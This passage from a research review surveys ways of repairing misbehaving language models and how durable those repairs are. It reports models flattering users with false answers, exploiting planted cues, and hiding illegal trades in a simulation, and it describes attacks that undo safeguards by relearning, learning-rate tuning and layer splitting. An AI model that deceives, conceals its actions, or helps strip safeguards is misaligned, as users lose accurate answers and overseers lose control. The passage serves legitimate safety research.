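Gradient ascent is another example of damage that can look like a repair. On Qwen3-4B, it nearly stopped the model from choosing the planted option, cutting the exploit rate to 0.6%, the lowest of any method, but the model then answered only 0.7% of the cued questions correctly. On GPT-OSS-20B, it preserved accuracy on questions without the cue but left the exploit rate at 44.7%.

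### Why the broad misalignment stayed away

For the broadly misaligned organism, further training consisted of up to three passes over the same 6,000 insecure-code examples. Here, GRPO and PEARL both began with a short round of SFT. The table shows misalignment rates.

| Starting model | No further training | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never misaligned | 1.45% | 13.31% | 26.52% |
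| SFT on secure code | 4.58% | 11.29% | 16.84% |
| SFT on safety examples | 3.83% | 7.21% | 14.82% |
| Prefix-SFT | 1.56% | 5.12% | 12.54% |
| GRPO | 3.15% | 4.30% | 6.28% |
| PEARL | 1.02% | 1.15% | 1.67% |

Every repaired model in the table took longer to become misaligned than the model in the top row, which had never had the fault. By that standard, none of the repairs failed, although SFT seems at first to have failed and PEARL to have lasted.

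The rates are therefore weak evidence of how much of the old fault was still in the weights. They mainly show that the repairs made the model harder to misalign, and that PEARL did so most effectively. Removing the old fault and making the model resistant to new misalignment would both be useful to a developer. To tell the two effects apart, the team could have given the never-misaligned model the same safety training before the insecure code, as Xu, Xu and Zhu did with their twins for image classifiers. The cheating experiment has no reported comparison with a model never trained to cheat, so the return of cheating after 2,000 examples could be partly new learning.

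PEARL's advantage over GRPO is also smaller than it appears in the table, because PEARL generates up to three times as many answers per prompt and the initial SFT made GRPO worse on this organism. When He and colleagues skipped the SFT and let GRPO generate as many answers as PEARL, GRPO's rate after 18,000 examples was 1.50% (12 of 800 test answers), compared with 0.12% (1 of 800) for PEARL.

GPT-4o-mini scored PEARL's answers during training and also graded the final test, so PEARL might have learned to produce answers that suit that particular judge. The team checked this with three other judges, and they still ranked PEARL well ahead. On 48 further questions that had played no part in the repair, PEARL also stayed at 2.0% after 18,000 examples. None of these tests included the coding prompts that exposed harmful behaviour in Dubiński and colleagues' repaired models. Those prompts would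 be the most informative ones to add.

Harmless reasoning training did not bring broad misalignment back after any repair, and after SFT it reduced the rate from 3.62% to 0.88%. This result may differ from the one for cheating because worked solutions to maths problems are more like multiple-choice questions than like advice about boredom or money.

### Unlearning when a model deceives

Both of those faults came from training that He and colleagues chose. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, worked on a fault already present in two public reasoning models, QwQ-32B and a 32-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1. These models often answer factual questions correctly, but they often agree with a wrong answer if the user suggests it and the system prompt makes pleasing the user their main objective.

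Tang and Khanna count this as deception because the model's statement contradicts the answer it gives in a neutral setting. One could also call it obedience, since the system prompt contains an instruction to agree. But it also happened without that instruction, in 8.8% of cases for QwQ and 16.9% for R1.

Ordinary unlearning would be the wrong tool here because it would remove a fact the model still needs. A model that told a user the Japanese bombed Sydney in February 1942 should still know that the town was Darwin. The repair has to stop the pressure from triggering the false answer.

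So each item in their forget set contains one question in two contexts, with pressure (c⁺) and without (c⁻), and the model's own answers to both. An item is included only if the model answers correctly without pressure and asserts the false claim under pressure. No human labels are needed, and each model's forget set consists of its own failures. Most items involve a flattering assistant like the one above. A smaller group uses personas, such as a spokesperson for Purdue Pharma who denies that the company misled doctors about OxyContin.

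Two existing approaches carry over to these pairs. NPO makes the deceptive answer less likely. *Counterfactual distillation* trains the model to respond under pressure exactly as it did without it:

L_CD(θ) = −mean of log p_θ(t, y | x, c⁺)

where x is the question, y is the model's honest answer from the neutral context, and t is the reasoning that led to it. This is overwrite fine-tuning with social pressure in place of a trigger.

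### Context blindness

Counterfactual distillation removed almost all of the deception, and scores in maths and general knowledge barely changed. Yet the repaired models had become worse assistants in a way those tests could not detect. Tang and Khanna gave them 30 secrets to keep, such as plans for a surprise party, and 500 prompts with a simple formatting rule in the system prompt. They also checked how often the models mentioned the user in their reasoning when under pressure.

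| Model and repair | Deception | Secrets kept, of 30 | Formatting rules followed | Reasoning mentions the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, none | 66.6% | 27 | 94.2% | 99.8% |
| QwQ, NPO | 2.5% | 18 | 96.6% | 99.9% |
| QwQ, counterfactual distillation | 0.7% | 2 | 74.8% | 34% |
| QwQ, PACT | 1.0% | 28 | 93.6% | 99.4% |
| R1, none | 50.4% | 28 | 82.4% | 91.1% |
| R1, NPO | 25.0% | 25 | 82.6% | 76% |
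| R1, counterfactual distillation | 2.5% | 2 | 54.8% | 14% |
| R1, PACT | 2.5% | 25 | 81.4% | 97.8% |

They call this damage *context blindness*. The honest reasoning came from a prompt without any pressure, so it never mentions the system prompt or the user's opinion. A model trained to reproduce that reasoning on prompts that do apply pressure learns to reason as though neither were there, and it then overlooks harmless instructions too. QwQ obeyed a rule against commas every time before the repair and 20% of the time after it.

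The same thing could happen when a defender overwrites a backdoor. If the trigger is an ordinary phrase such as the current year, a model that learns to answer as if the phrase were absent might also ignore the date when it matters. MMLU, the usual check on utility, would not detect this.

NPO kept more of the context but left a quarter of the deception in R1. Its 2.5% on QwQ also makes the repair look better than it was, because QwQ answered only 22.4% of the questions correctly under pressure, against 72.7% without it. QwQ often dropped the false claim but kept the flattery, telling users that their guess was very close.

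### PACT: notice the pressure and answer honestly

Tang and Khanna's own method, *PACT*, changes the target and adds a retain set:

L_PACT(θ) = −mean of log p_θ(a + t, y | x, c⁺) − λ · mean of log p_θ(r | s, u)

In the first term, a is a short passage at the start of the reasoning. It notes that the system prompt calls for agreement, repeats the user's guess and states an intention to work the question out on its merits. The second term trains the model to keep giving its original responses r to harmless pairs of system prompt s and user message u, including pairs that involve formatting rules, personas and secrets. The weight λ is 1.

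The method's two parts, the new reasoning and the retain set, repair different parts of the damage. With the new reasoning alone, QwQ nearly always mentioned the user but kept only 9 secrets, whereas the retain set alone led it to keep 26 but mention the user in 40% of its reasoning. The full method cut deception from 66.6% to 1.0% in QwQ and from 50.4% to 2.5% in R1, though three answers from each model still failed.

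PACT's scores for context make it look a little better than it is, because its retain set contains the same kinds of task as the tests, though not the same tasks. The model also mentions the user because its training examples start with a sentence that mentions the user. The paper notes that nobody has checked whether a monitor reading the model's reasoning would detect pressure as reliably as before.

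Another drawback of PACT is that repaired models agree less often with users who are right. When QwQ couldn't answer a question correctly by itself, it accepted a correct suggestion 82% of the time before PACT and 30% of the time afterwards. This may be a sensible change, since QwQ can't tell good suggestions from bad ones in such cases, but some users would find it stubborn.

The repair also generalises less well than the headline figures suggest. Tang and Khanna tested counterfactual distillation, which trains the model towards the same answers. On new questions with persona prompts like the Purdue Pharma one, it only halved the rate of lying, from 44.1% to 20.9% in QwQ and from 34.5% to 17.5% in R1. In a simulated trading job, most versions of the repair reduced illegal trades, but models that still traded illegally concealed it as often as before.

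### Ten examples bring most of the deception back

Tang and Khanna then trained the repaired models on ten deceptive answers, one per step. The table gives the percentage of test questions on which an automatic text matcher found the false claim. The matcher is less strict than the judge used for the earlier deception figures, so its rates are somewhat higher.

| Model | Before any repair | After PACT | Ten answers from the forget set | Ten answers to new questions |
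|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 71.1% | 2.9% | 59.3% | 71.8% |
| R1 | 63.1% | 6.8% | 78.6% | 77.7% |

Counterfactual distillation did no better. Teaching the model to acknowledge the pressure thus had little effect on durability.

Settling how much of this is relearning would require a comparison with a version of QwQ or R1 that never learned to flatter, and none exists. The team instead gave the same ten examples to the unrepaired models and looked only at questions those models had previously answered without sycophancy. QwQ now gave sycophantic answers to 44% of these questions and R1 to 31%. These rates are lower than in the repaired models, but sycophancy should be harder to induce on questions where the models had not shown it under pressure before.

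The models' hidden states give clearer evidence of suppression. After counterfactual distillation, a simple classifier could still identify from them which prompts contained pressure, with 93% to 99% accuracy. At layer 8, the direction separating prompts with pressure from those without was almost unchanged. At layer 56, near the end, the hidden states had moved to the opposite side along that direction. The model evidently still detects the pressure but cancels its effect in later layers, and a few training steps can undo such a correction.

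Ordinary use seems much safer. After counterfactual distillation, 100 training steps on the model's own honest answers to related questions left the rate of the behaviour at 2.2% in QwQ and 5.8% in R1. The main danger is that someone will deliberately restore the behaviour, which takes only ten examples and a copy of the weights.

### What hardening bought and cost

To resist such a person, Tang and Khanna added a term similar to tamper-resistant training. At each step, the software simulates an attack by training the model on a deceptive answer 16 times. It then measures the attacked model's loss on the honest answer and adjusts the original weights to reduce that loss. The added term makes each step take about ten times as much computation.

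They added this to counterfactual distillation, not to PACT. Training on ten answers from the forget set then raised the rate to only 4.0% in QwQ and 10.7% in R1, instead of 65.2% and 82.5%. But 25 answers brought QwQ back to 85.7%, and 50 brought R1 to 67.0%. An attacker with only ten answers could triple the learning rate, which brought the rate to 72.9% in QwQ and 49.5% in R1.

The hardening also made context blindness worse. QwQ kept 2 secrets after hardening, compared with 20 after counterfactual distillation on the same examples, and followed 70.6% of the formatting rules, down from 89.4%. R1 kept more secrets than after distillation, 12 instead of 5, but followed only 45.0% of the rules, down from 64.2%. In both models the reasoning almost stopped mentioning the user. PACT's retain set might prevent some of this loss, but Tang and Khanna have not yet combined it with the hardening.

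## What makes a repair last longer?

A repair lasts longer when it leaves less of the old knowledge in the weights. In small experiments, a repaired model copied into mostly new weights relearned that knowledge almost as slowly as a retrained model did. Training a model to resist relearning usually delays the knowledge's return by tens or hundreds of training steps, and it can greatly reduce the model's general ability.

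### Rehearsing the attack

One approach is to simulate relearning during the repair and adjust the model until the relearning fails. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call their version TAR, for tampering attack resistance. (Tang and Khanna's hardening against deception used a similar loop.) TAR begins with ordinary unlearning, which pushes the hidden state of each token in the forget text towards a random vector. It then repeats these steps 750 times:

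1. *Inner loop.* Copy the current weights θ and fine-tune the copy on dangerous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At several points along that run, measure a tamper-resistance loss L_TR, which is low if the attacked copy still can't predict the dangerous text.
3. *Outer loop.* Use the gradients of L_TR to update θ, the weights from before the attack, together with the gradient of a retain loss. Discard the copy.

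The whole objective is

min over θ of λ_TR · mean over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Computing the exact gradient with respect to θ would require differentiating through all 64 attack steps. That would take too much computation, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights.

TAR's L_TR rewards high entropy after the attack, meaning predictions spread evenly over the whole vocabulary. This eventually blocked the simulated attacker throughout the run. The team also tried the more obvious choice, the attacker's own loss with its sign reversed, but the model learned to make the attacker's loss explode for the first few steps, after which the attack recovered.

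The tests of TAR used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The original model scored 70.5% on WMDP's biology questions. After the attacks, a model repaired with RMU averaged 64.9%, and one repaired with TAR averaged 35.2%. On chemistry and cybersecurity, the TAR model stayed within four points of the 25% expected from guessing.

The method lowered accuracy on general-knowledge questions outside the forgotten subject by an average of 10.6 points. When the forgotten subject was biology, this accuracy fell from 67.3% to 54.7%. Lowering λ_TR from 4 to 1 kept it at 62.5% but raised biology accuracy after the attacks to 39.9%. Training also requires simulated attacks totaling 48,000 fine-tuning steps.

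TAR protects best against attacks similar to those simulated during its training. One early version failed when the attacker trained the model first on harmless text and then on biology, which brought accuracy back to 58.7%. Adding a short version of this attack to the inner loop reduced accuracy after the attack to 29.7%. However, developers can only add attacks that someone has already thought of.

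The order of the attacker's examples also matters. Because of a software bug, the original tests included only orders already used in training. With the bug fixed, resistance was consistent for 500 steps but varied at 1,000.

A model repaired with TAR can still be fine-tuned for harmless purposes. Training on economics raised the model's economics score by five points and its biology score by only two. But a failed attack tends to severely damage the model's general ability, so an honest user whose data happened to contain some of the forgotten material could end up with a poor model.

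### Looking for flat ground

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) replaces the 64-step rehearsal with a single calculated step. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, apply it to the forget loss:

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + δ) ] + λ · L_retain(θ)

The inner maximum finds the change δ, no longer than ρ, that undoes the most unlearning. The outer minimum looks for weights where even that change does little. For small ρ, the worst change points straight up the gradient, δ* = ρ · ∇L_forget / ‖∇L_forget‖, and the forget term becomes approximately

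L_forget(θ) + ρ · ‖∇L_forget(θ)‖

So SAM penalises points where the loss is steep. With ρ = 0.01, a point with a forget loss of 1.00 and a gradient of length 5 counts as 1.05. A flatter point with a forget loss of 1.02 and a gradient of length 1 counts as 1.03, so it scores better under SAM.

The table shows the effect of adding SAM to NPO on Zephyr-7B. The first four columns of figures give accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. Randomised smoothing is a related method that averages the forget loss over random changes instead of taking the worst one.

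| Repair | Before relearning | 20 forget examples | 60 forget examples | 20 examples, three passes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% | 44% |
| NPO with SAM | 26% | 30% | 55% | 41% | 42% |
| NPO with randomised smoothing | 26% | 35% | 59% | 58% | 41% |

SAM helped most when the attacker had only 20 examples. With 60, most of the knowledge returned even with SAM. This is unsurprising, because the objective protects only a small neighbourhood around the model's weights, and further training can move the weights outside it. SAM also held up better than plain NPO after fine-tuning on unrelated text, such as news and maths problems.

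The radius needs tuning. At ρ = 0.001 SAM gave little protection, and at 0.1 it interfered with the unlearning itself.

### Avoiding features that other text shares

How long a repair lasts may depend more on where it changes the model than on how flat the loss is there. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected the outputs of Llama-3.1-8B's MLP layers on forget text and found the directions in which they vary most. A few *dominant components*, shared by many texts, account for most of the variation. The rest is spread over many *minor components*. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change, but much less of the change in the minor components.

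Their theory gives the share of the change in component k that relearning reverses as

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σₖ² · T)

where σₖ² is the variance along the component, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. If c·σₖ² is 1 for a dominant component and 0.01 for a minor one, three steps reverse 95% of the first change and 3% of the second. The derivation treats the model as roughly linear and assumes that the relearning text has the same dominant components as the forget text.

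Two methods keep unlearning away from the dominant components. *Collapse of irrelevant representations* (CIR), which Sondej and Yang introduced in 2025, removes them from the gradient before each update. *Minor component unlearning* (MCU), the method that Xiao and colleagues propose, removes them from the hidden state h before calculating the forget loss:

P(h) = h − Σₖ ⟨h, vₖ⟩ vₖ

The sum runs over K directions vₖ, which are the direction of the average hidden state and the top K − 1 components. If h is (5, 0.3) and the only dominant direction is (1, 0), then P(h) is (0, 0.3), so the loss depends only on the small second number.

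The team tested both methods with Deeb and Roger's procedure, retraining each model on 80% of the forgotten facts and testing it on the other 20%. A forget loss called MLP Breaking gave the best results. It rotates the MLP outputs on forget text until they are orthogonal to the original ones. The MMLU scores in the table were measured after the cybersecurity repair.

| Repair | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Cybersecurity, relearned | Biology, unlearned | Biology, relearned | MMLU |
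|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | – | 64.0% | – | 65.1% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% | 61.8% |
| with MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 29.1% | 57.5% | 60.4% |
| with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% | 65.0% |
| with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.7% |

With both methods, biology accuracy after relearning was barely above chance, and the model lost almost none of its general knowledge. That is a much better tradeoff than TAR's, although TAR was tested against different attacks.

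CIR accounted for most of the resistance to relearning. MCU by itself made little difference, and the paper's preferred measure, the gap between the unlearned and relearned scores, overstates MCU's contribution. On cybersecurity, adding MCU to CIR shrank the gap from 17.0 points to 5.7, but half of that reduction came from a higher score before relearning. The other half came from a 5.6-point drop in the relearned score.

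Still, the choice of directions clearly matters. When the team removed random directions instead of the dominant ones, the relearned cybersecurity score was 37.6%, about the same as with CIR alone. The number of directions, K, can also matter. With K = 2, MCU made the biology repair less durable than CIR alone, while values from 4 to 32 all worked well.

Xiao and colleagues also tried SAM, with inconsistent results. It sometimes narrowed the gap slightly, often with some loss of utility. Their experiments don't establish why, but a flat region offers limited protection if training on almost any related text pushes the weights back along the directions the repair moved them.

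### Copying the repaired model into new weights

TAR, SAM, CIR and MCU all edit the original model's weights, whereas Lee and colleagues mostly replace them. They first unlearn with an ordinary method, then *distil* the result by training a second model, the student, to reproduce the next-token probabilities of the repaired model, the teacher. The student starts from random weights and is trained only on the teacher's outputs. If unlearning merely suppressed the teacher's Korean, those outputs still contain little Korean for the student to learn.

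The team tested this on their small bilingual model and on another that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. They then tried to retrain the lost skill into each model at several learning rates, for up to 500 steps, and counted the most successful attempt. The students relearned far more slowly than their teachers, in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

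A teacher that unlearns poorly produces a worse student. After RMU, the arithmetic teacher solved only 62% of the problems it was meant to keep solving and still solved 6.8% of the forbidden ones. After MaxEnt, which trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible tokens in forget text, the figures were 80% and 1.3%. The repair was also less durable in the RMU teacher's student than in the MaxEnt teacher's.

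Training a student from scratch takes a lot of computation, so the team developed a cheaper version called UNDO (unlearn, noise, distil on outputs). It starts the student from a damaged copy of the repaired model:

θ_student = (1 − α) · θ_repaired + α · β · N

N is a set of random weights, β sets the strength of the noise, and α sets how much of the old model to destroy. With α = 0.6, a weight of 0.30 shrinks to 0.12 and gains a little noise. Distillation then continues until the student recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set or the pretraining text runs out.

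Raising α made the repair last longer, but distillation also took longer. For Korean, even α = 0.2 helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. The strength of the noise mattered much less than α.

At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the durability of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the compute. But Lee and colleagues measure compute in training steps, and each distillation step must run the teacher as well as train the student. If running the teacher adds a third to the compute for each step, UNDO uses 80–107% of the compute of retraining, which is little or no saving. The stronger argument for UNDO is that it needs almost no labelled data. A developer who already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one can also unlearn first with little extra compute.

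The evidence from a more realistic model is weaker. On Gemma-2-2B, UNDO slowed the relearning of WMDP knowledge but lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The team used only α = 0.25 and distilled on text amounting to 0.015% of the original pretraining data, which they think was too little. The test therefore doesn't show how well UNDO would work at full strength on a model of useful size.

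### How well prevention holds

Filtering and knowledge localisation happen during pretraining, so they are not post-hoc repairs, but they give some idea of what a lasting repair would have to match.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering out text about biology relevant to weapons. The filtering took less than 1% of the training compute. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text about such biology over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after the initial training.

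The models trained on filtered data were compared mainly with models that had undergone circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's hidden states on harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not raise the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology.

Filtering can't stop a model from using information in the prompt. The filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a passage containing the answer. Teaching the models false biology gave no convincing improvement over filtering and often raised their test scores.

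A filter has to find the unwanted text first. Shilov and colleagues relax this requirement with *selective gradient masking* (SGTM), which confines a subject to weights that the developer can later delete. The developer reserves some attention heads and MLP units for the subject and trains as follows:

- Text labelled as biology updates only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as something else passes through the model with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
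- Text with an uncertain label updates everything.

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. In a test on a small bilingual model that had to forget Spanish, the Spanish text missed in labeling still mostly updated the reserved weights, so zeroing those weights also removed much of what the model had learned from that text. If the developer filters the training data instead, what the model learns from any missed text can spread through the whole model.

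A model with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia with SGTM, needed 92 million tokens of biology text to return to the normal level. That is as many as after strict filtering and seven times as many as after RMU. SGTM took about 6% more compute to reach the same general performance. Among models of 8 to 64 million weights, the larger ones leaked less knowledge out of the reserved part, but models this small are weak evidence about commercial ones.

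### No method survived every learning rate

How long a defence lasts depends heavily on the attacker's settings. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared ten earlier defences at five learning rates. It measured how many training steps a model took to reach 60% on WMDP's biology questions, up to a limit of about 510 steps. The table shows some of the results. All the models are versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct except the filtered one, which comes from O'Brien and colleagues.

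| Model | Learning rate 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | not reached | 30 | 23 |
| NPO | not reached | 40 | 46 |
| NPO with SAM | not reached | 43 | 63 |
| TAR | not reached | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered training data | – | not reached | 126 |

TAR looks excellent at the lowest learning rate, with an accuracy of 31% after 510 steps, but it lasted 66 steps at ten times that rate. SAM added little to NPO except at the highest rate. All ten defences failed at at least one rate. The main comparison doesn't include CIR, MCU or distillation, so those still need the same test.

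The figure of 126 steps for filtering is hard to reconcile with the 10,000 that O'Brien and colleagues report. The reason is unclear, but the test may be partly responsible. The unrepaired Llama started at only 48% and passed 60% within ten steps, which seems too fast for learning much biology, so it may have learned how to handle the questions instead. O'Brien's team had found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the public biology test, and they removed questions that models could answer without knowing the subject. A filtered model could therefore gain points on the test behind the 126-step figure without learning the biology needed for O'Brien's test.

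### Why slowing the attacker has a limit

Rosati and colleagues also ask whether any defence of this kind could work in principle. Their argument starts from the *curvature* of the loss, L, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. High curvature forces training to take small steps. For a bowl-shaped loss, even the fastest method that uses only gradients is guaranteed to get within ε of the minimum only after

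k ≥ √(2 · L · d² / ε) − 1

steps, where d is the distance from the starting weights to the minimum. Raising L by a factor of 10,000 therefore raises this number about a hundredfold.

A defender could try to trap training in a bad local minimum, increase the distance d, or increase the curvature L. Bad minima are rare in large networks, hard to find and fairly easy to escape. The distance is usually short, because a pretrained model already lies close to good weights for most new tasks. The remaining option is to increase the curvature.

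A defender can raise curvature without changing the model's answers. Suppose a model multiplies its input by 1, and the defender replaces this with a multiplication by 10,000 followed by one by 0.0001. The gradient for the second weight is now 10,000 times as large, and each change in that weight moves the output 10,000 times as far. One step of plain gradient descent on it therefore moves the output 100 million times as far as before. Training diverges unless the learning rate is so small that the updates have no effect.

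The team's own method, SpecDef, does this to a few of a model's weight matrices and adds layers that cancel the effect on the output. With a multiplier of 10,000, every attempt to relearn biology with the standard optimiser broke the model within about ten steps, at all five learning rates. SpecDef hardly changed benchmark scores, but it blocks all fine-tuning, including harmless fine-tuning, and someone who recognises the added layers can merge them back.

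Hiding the layers better wouldn't solve the problem, because an attacker can split every layer. Splitting each of the n layers into k parts reduces the multiplier each part needs to at most M^(1/k), where M is the largest multiplier in any layer, and adds at most (k − 1) · n layers. If M is a billion and k is 4, each part needs a multiplier of at most about 178. In an experiment with one protected layer, splitting let the model reach 61% in 30 steps. When SpecDef protected every layer of a small model, the attacker had to make the model 4 to 10 times larger, which takes much more compute but is possible.

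Rosati and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, changing the weight matrices is the only way to raise curvature without limit. Any defence that relies on raising curvature this way is therefore open to the same attack.

The proof concerns defences that slow training, so it doesn't show that removing knowledge is futile. Training has to move a model further if it lacks the knowledge, so d is larger. Rosati and colleagues expect d to be small in fine-tuning, which is plausible for an ability that a repair has only suppressed. It is less plausible for a large body of facts that the model has never seen, since Shilov's strictly filtered model needed 92 million tokens.

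### Who controls the next training run

An attacker with open weights chooses the data, learning rate and optimiser, and can try again after every failure. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that someone can eventually get around tamper resistance. A delay of a few hundred training steps may still stop an unskilled attacker. It also makes ordinary users less likely to remove a safeguard by accident, the setting where Rosati and colleagues think slowing training is useful.

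A repair can be much less durable if the developer keeps the weights private. If customers can fine-tune the model only through the developer's own service, the developer can set the learning rate, limit the number of steps and screen the data. It can also test each new version for the old fault before anyone uses it, and restore the previous weights if the fault has returned. Screening alone would miss some cases, since harmless-looking text can restore forgotten answers, but testing afterwards doesn't require recognising the dangerous data.

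Keeping the weights private also makes it less of a problem that a filtered model can use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could connect the model to a database of sensitive biology only for trusted users. With open weights, anyone who has sensitive documents can put them in the prompt.
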